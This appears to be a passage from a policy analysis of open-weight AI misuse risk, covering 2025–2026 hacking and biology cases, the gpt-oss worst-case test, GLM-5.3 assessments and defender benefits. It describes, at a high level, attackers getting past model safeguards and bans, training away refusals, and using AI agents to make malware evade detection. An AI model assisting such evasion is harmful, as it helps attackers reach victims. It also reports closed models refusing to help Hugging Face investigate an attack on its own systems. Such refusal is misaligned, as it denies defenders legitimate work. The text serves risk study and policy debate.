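| Espionage by a suspected Chinese state group, disclosed November 2025 | Claude | About 30 targets and a small number of successful break-ins; the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work |
| Sexualised images, around the new year of 2026 | Grok | About 3 million images in 11 days |
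| Political hacking by one person, spring 2026 | Claude | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 |
| Fake dating apps, April 2026 | Claude, with other models in smaller roles | More than 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 users in two weeks |

According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations in its 2026 report relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers still used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, but AI did work that used to require a team. A suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. If attackers can already do this with a closed model, an open-weight model of similar ability adds less risk than a comparison with web search would suggest.

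But producing a lot of content does not always cause harm. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of the content that Anthropic found drew little visible response. Reviewers of the disinformation study had pointed out in 2024 that writing accounts for little of the cost of such operations.

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and the company did not claim they meant harm. One group wanted help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Another researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The cases show that people with relevant expertise are willing to get around access restrictions to use these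 models, but not that anyone was building a weapon.

### Criminal use of open models and the gap in the records

The clearest evidence that criminals use open models involves image generation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The record of misuse for language models consists of scattered cases. In 2025, Ukrainian investigators found malware that used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write its commands during an attack. They linked it to a Russian state hacking group, and Google's threat analysts described the same malware that November. The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's online service rather than a private copy. The same year, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich examined two chatbots sold to criminals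 under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on Grok, so criminals in the same market were evidently being offered both open-weight and closed models.

Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so the longer list of closed-model cases does not show that criminals prefer them. Anthropic can read the requests that reach its servers, investigate them and publish what it finds. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the developer has no log to examine. Investigators learn about it only if they seize the machine, capture the malware or find some other trace. Anthropic saw one such trace when it found that a Chinese researcher building software for attacks on air defences was running a private model on an internal network alongside Claude.

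The published cases of closed-model misuse are a biased sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and it could not include misuse it failed to detect. Other developers may search less thoroughly or publish less. Popularity also affects the number of reported cases, because a model with more users will tend to have more criminal users even if it gives them no special advantage.

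A complete count would still not measure marginal risk, because it would not show what the same attackers would have done without the open model. The open model added little risk if they would have kept using Claude, but a lot if bans and refusals would have stopped them. The closed-model baseline therefore depends largely on how well closed developers' safeguards work.

### Monitoring, bans and recall

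In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that open-weight models potentially carry more risk because developers find it very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* of open models had made the same case, adding that people can download a model anonymously, so there is nobody to ban. It complained that Amodei had left open models out of a long essay on AI risk, although they would undermine most of the defences he proposed.

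The bird flu case shows that safeguards can limit the help a closed model gives. Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were among the company's weakest models, and it judged that they had given mainly clerical help. If an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's best had been available, the researcher could have used it without these obstacles.

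The Grok case supports both sides. xAI's image tool was closed, yet its safeguards were so poor that people used it to produce abusive images on a huge scale. But xAI was able to restrict the tool within weeks, which the developer of a downloaded image model can't do.

The most direct reply to Amodei is that detection and bans often fail. In the Zhang study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The researchers supplied the tool, so the figure does not show how long real attackers would have kept their accounts. The chikungunya case gives some idea, because Anthropic banned the operators of the platform those virus researchers used in May 2026, and the operators were back within days. They also changed their service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The political hacker ran a month-long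 campaign using access stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate users.

On this evidence, the closed-model baseline for determined attackers is interrupted access, often to weaker models, that takes effort to keep. These obstacles may only inconvenience a state agency but be enough to stop a beginner. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have stricter safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards work, although attackers who escaped detection would not appear in the figures.

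Developers also often cannot tell legitimate work from malicious work, in biology as much as in software security. Anthropic's filters deliberately let through most of the toxin research in two of its five biology cases, because the same work could produce painkillers. Stricter filters can block legitimate work, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems. Anthropic proposes to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. A developer that publishes weights cannot distinguish between users in this way, because everyone gets the same file.

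Amodei wants mandatory safety tests rather than a ban, and writes in the Anthropic statement that testing should decide whether open models pose more risk. He doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The balance could be quite different for hacking, where companies can sometimes fix a flaw in hours.

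Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has worked on Meta's Llama models, accepts much of the case against using closed models as the baseline but still wants more open releases. He argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers are unlikely to depend heavily on services where dedicated teams watch for and block them. They can instead use open models, which he estimates are only a few months behind, and make them more useful for attacks by removing the safety training and training them further. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag in hacking ability is similar, according to The Decoder.

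If Saxe is right about what attackers prefer, closed models are a poor substitute for open ones, and the advocates lose one of their main arguments. The cases Anthropic found show that some serious attackers, including state espionage groups, do use closed models. But the more careful attackers Saxe has in mind are the least likely to appear in a report like Anthropic's.

Saxe favours release for other reasons. He thinks defenders have more people, more computing power and more to gain from AI, since skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. He adds that attackers have had capable tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. Above all, he fears that American companies will stop competing and Chinese open models will end up running commands on servers throughout the democracies. He accepts that stronger American open models would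 add risk by giving attackers more capability they could use unobserved, but argues that this danger is much smaller than that of depending on models under Chinese control.

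## What two releases added: gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, together with a study of its misuse risk. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence about the risk of a model whose refusals anyone can train away. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking. They then compared the result with models that attackers might already use.

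The assumed attacker had technical experts and perhaps a million dollars or more to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. If gpt-oss stayed weak even for such an attacker, ordinary criminals would have little to gain from it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had rated it below "High" capability, the level at which the company considers a model a serious added danger. In biology, a High model makes novices meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat. The table shows how the strengthened gpt-oss compared with the other models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

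| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with earlier open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
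| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Break-ins to simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing, though the model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. The training barely helped in hacking. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

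OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the strengthened model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. The company also found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Only the second reason is about marginal risk, since the first is about how dangerous the model is in itself.

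If o3's safeguards work even part of the time, the biology comparison with o3 understates the risk that gpt-oss adds. The comparison used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. This assumes that the public version's safeguards fail completely.

By contrast, the comparison with open models overstates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI strengthened gpt-oss but not its rivals, so some of that lead would disappear if an attacker put the same effort into DeepSeek or Kimi. OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with other open models on hacking, and its case for release there rested on gpt-oss being weak in absolute terms.

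These are test scores, mostly on harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Even so, OpenAI made the kind of measurement that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing in 2024. For biology, the results support the claim that gpt-oss added little to what open-weight models could already do in August 2025, but they don't support the same claim about any later model.

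### Small steps and a moving baseline

OpenAI's researchers warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". Suppose attackers succeed in 2% of attempts, and a regulator allows any release that raises this rate by no more than one percentage point. Ten releases that each add 0.5 points would all pass, but together they would raise the rate to 7%.

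Defenders of the marginal test reply that it still gives each developer the right answer, because withholding the tenth model would leave the success rate at 6.5% rather than return it to 2%.

The reply is correct about the tenth release but does not justify the regulator's rule. The rule decides all ten cases, so the right comparison is with a different rule, under which the rate might have stayed near 2%. The half-point figure may also understate the effect of a single release, because rivals can build on the published weights and the next developer will cite them as part of the baseline.

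If the regulator also capped the total increase at three points, the first six releases would use up the allowance and the seventh would fail. That seems hard on the seventh developer, whose model is no worse than the six before it. A cap also restrains only the developers subject to it, and many leading open-weight models come from China.

Tracking the total requires repeating comparable tests every year, which few organisations do, but the available results give a rough idea of how hacking ability has changed. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints. In October 2026, the security research firm Irregular reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of its 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*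 (2026). The tests differ, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the size of the increase, but the fixed-baseline total has clearly gone up.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It published the estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

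The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. A data analyst could solve the easiest, while the hardest need more than ten years of security experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name outside China) released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and they have no defenders watching the network. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

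A short lag between closed and open models can support either side of the argument. If attackers can already use the best closed models freely, an open model that arrives six months later adds little to what they can do. If monitoring and bans keep most attackers away from those models, the lag is how long defenders have before the same ability becomes available without those controls. AISI takes the second view and calls the lag preparation time.

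It also cautioned that the July result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large jumps in April. The next major Chinese release provided early evidence on that question.

### GLM-5.3 and its assessments

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, and that only selected security partners could use it during the delay. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

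A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also lists three protections that Z.ai said it had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, which is the only one of the three built into the weights.

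Two weeks is also a short head start compared with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations since April. Those organisations had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Safety may not be the only reason for a delay. Lambert's co-host Florian Brand remarks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) that developers increasingly keep a few weeks of exclusive access before publishing weights. Moonshot planned to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

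Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had judged in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. On September 17, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Anthropic ran the most direct comparison with a leading closed model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could build complete exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human help. GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. They also found GLM-5.3's safeguards much easier to get around than Claude's. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

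As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in the result. Lawfare relays a claim that leading American labs or their allies lobby the administration every few months to ban open-weight models, though Anthropic denies wanting a ban. A company that wants mandatory testing also benefits when an untested rival looks dangerous.

Other assessors nevertheless reached compatible conclusions. Irregular called GLM-5.3's performance the strongest it had recorded from an openly available model, though still behind that of the leading closed models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

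The exact lag depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's exploit test implies a shorter lag, which suggests that GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at writing exploits compared with its other hacking skills.

The Japanese result matters most for the argument that open weights add little misuse risk, because it uses the baseline that is easiest for a developer to pass. Being twice as good as its predecessor is a substantial improvement for GLM-5.3, at least in building exploits. Comparing it with closed models does not help the argument much either, because ordinary criminals could not sign up for Mythos Preview, which was about as good at this skill. GLM-5.3 therefore gave attackers a substantial new hacking capability,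 though it is still unclear how much harm they have done with it.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement on August 17 by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the best available. OpenAI had signed the open letter supporting open weights three weeks earlier.

### Harm since the release

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally favours them, argued on October 6 that little had changed. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of new damage. He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more incidents, but by accelerating existing trouble rather than creating a new kind. In his view, people who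 feared open weights had made a prediction that events could now prove wrong.

Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including GitLab, which people began to call "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and that he should have given more credit to people who had described the danger in measured terms.

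The wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence of what GLM-5.3 added. Closed models can find flaws too, and defenders can now fix the flaws that were disclosed. But disclosure also tells attackers where to look, and they can use any model to exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

Epoch AI tested that danger on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the finished update reaches users, and anyone can study those changes to work out what was wrong. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 this public information, and for about $1,000 of computing it produced an exploit that could read files on people's computers just by getting them to visit a malicious web page.

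*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian summary of the experiment, adds that the model succeeded on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on October 27, after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on it.

Lambert used the experiment to point out how much an attacker still has to do after building an exploit. The attacker has to put up a website and get people to visit it while they are still running a vulnerable version. The stolen files then have to be worth something, and the attacker has to use them without being caught. The delay between a published fix and a finished update was also a known weakness long before GLM-5.3, and skilled people could already exploit it. The model makes this cheaper and lets more people try.

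Those remaining steps may not hinder established criminals much, since they already know how to lure victims and sell what they steal. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy does not depend on any single difficult task. He expects the greater change to come from AI agents that criminals run privately and can use at every stage of an attack, from breaking in to spreading through a network. If he is right, a count of exploits understates how much an open model adds to misuse risk.

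The largest theft of the period, in which hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, does not settle the matter. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, using sham job interviews among other methods, and hijacked an AI tool.

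That tool belonged to Binance. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). None of these accounts attributes the theft to an open-weight model.

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The clearest case of hackers using an open-weight language model was still the malware that queried Qwen in 2025. Three months without a known disaster counts against the most alarming forecasts. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

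It is much weaker evidence that the added risk is low, because private use of an open model leaves few traces. Serious operations also take time. If a group began preparing when the weights came out and needed as long as the Binance thieves did, its victims might not know yet.

### What defenders gained

The best-documented benefit to defenders came from GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, its staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. Because they ran it on their own machines, they did not have to send sensitive logs to another company.

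The marginal test applies to benefits too. Hugging Face might have managed with an older open model, though with slower or poorer analysis, and a closed developer could have solved the problem by giving verified security teams a version that did not refuse. The case also doesn't show what defenders gained from GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2 was already available. It does show that waiting for a company's permission during an attack can be harmful. GLM-5.2 was a capable choice for the work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it rivalled leading American models at about half the cost.

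Although Saxe is alarmed about GLM-5.2, he thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, largely because it lets them find and fix bugs in bulk. In the same interview, ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, he predicts that states will further train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyberweapons.

His two views are compatible if defenders keep their lead. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk of automated flaw-finding as low partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Mythos Preview gave selected defenders such a lead for a few months. Small organisations outside the programme had no comparable tool then, and they are often the slowest to install the fixes that others produce.
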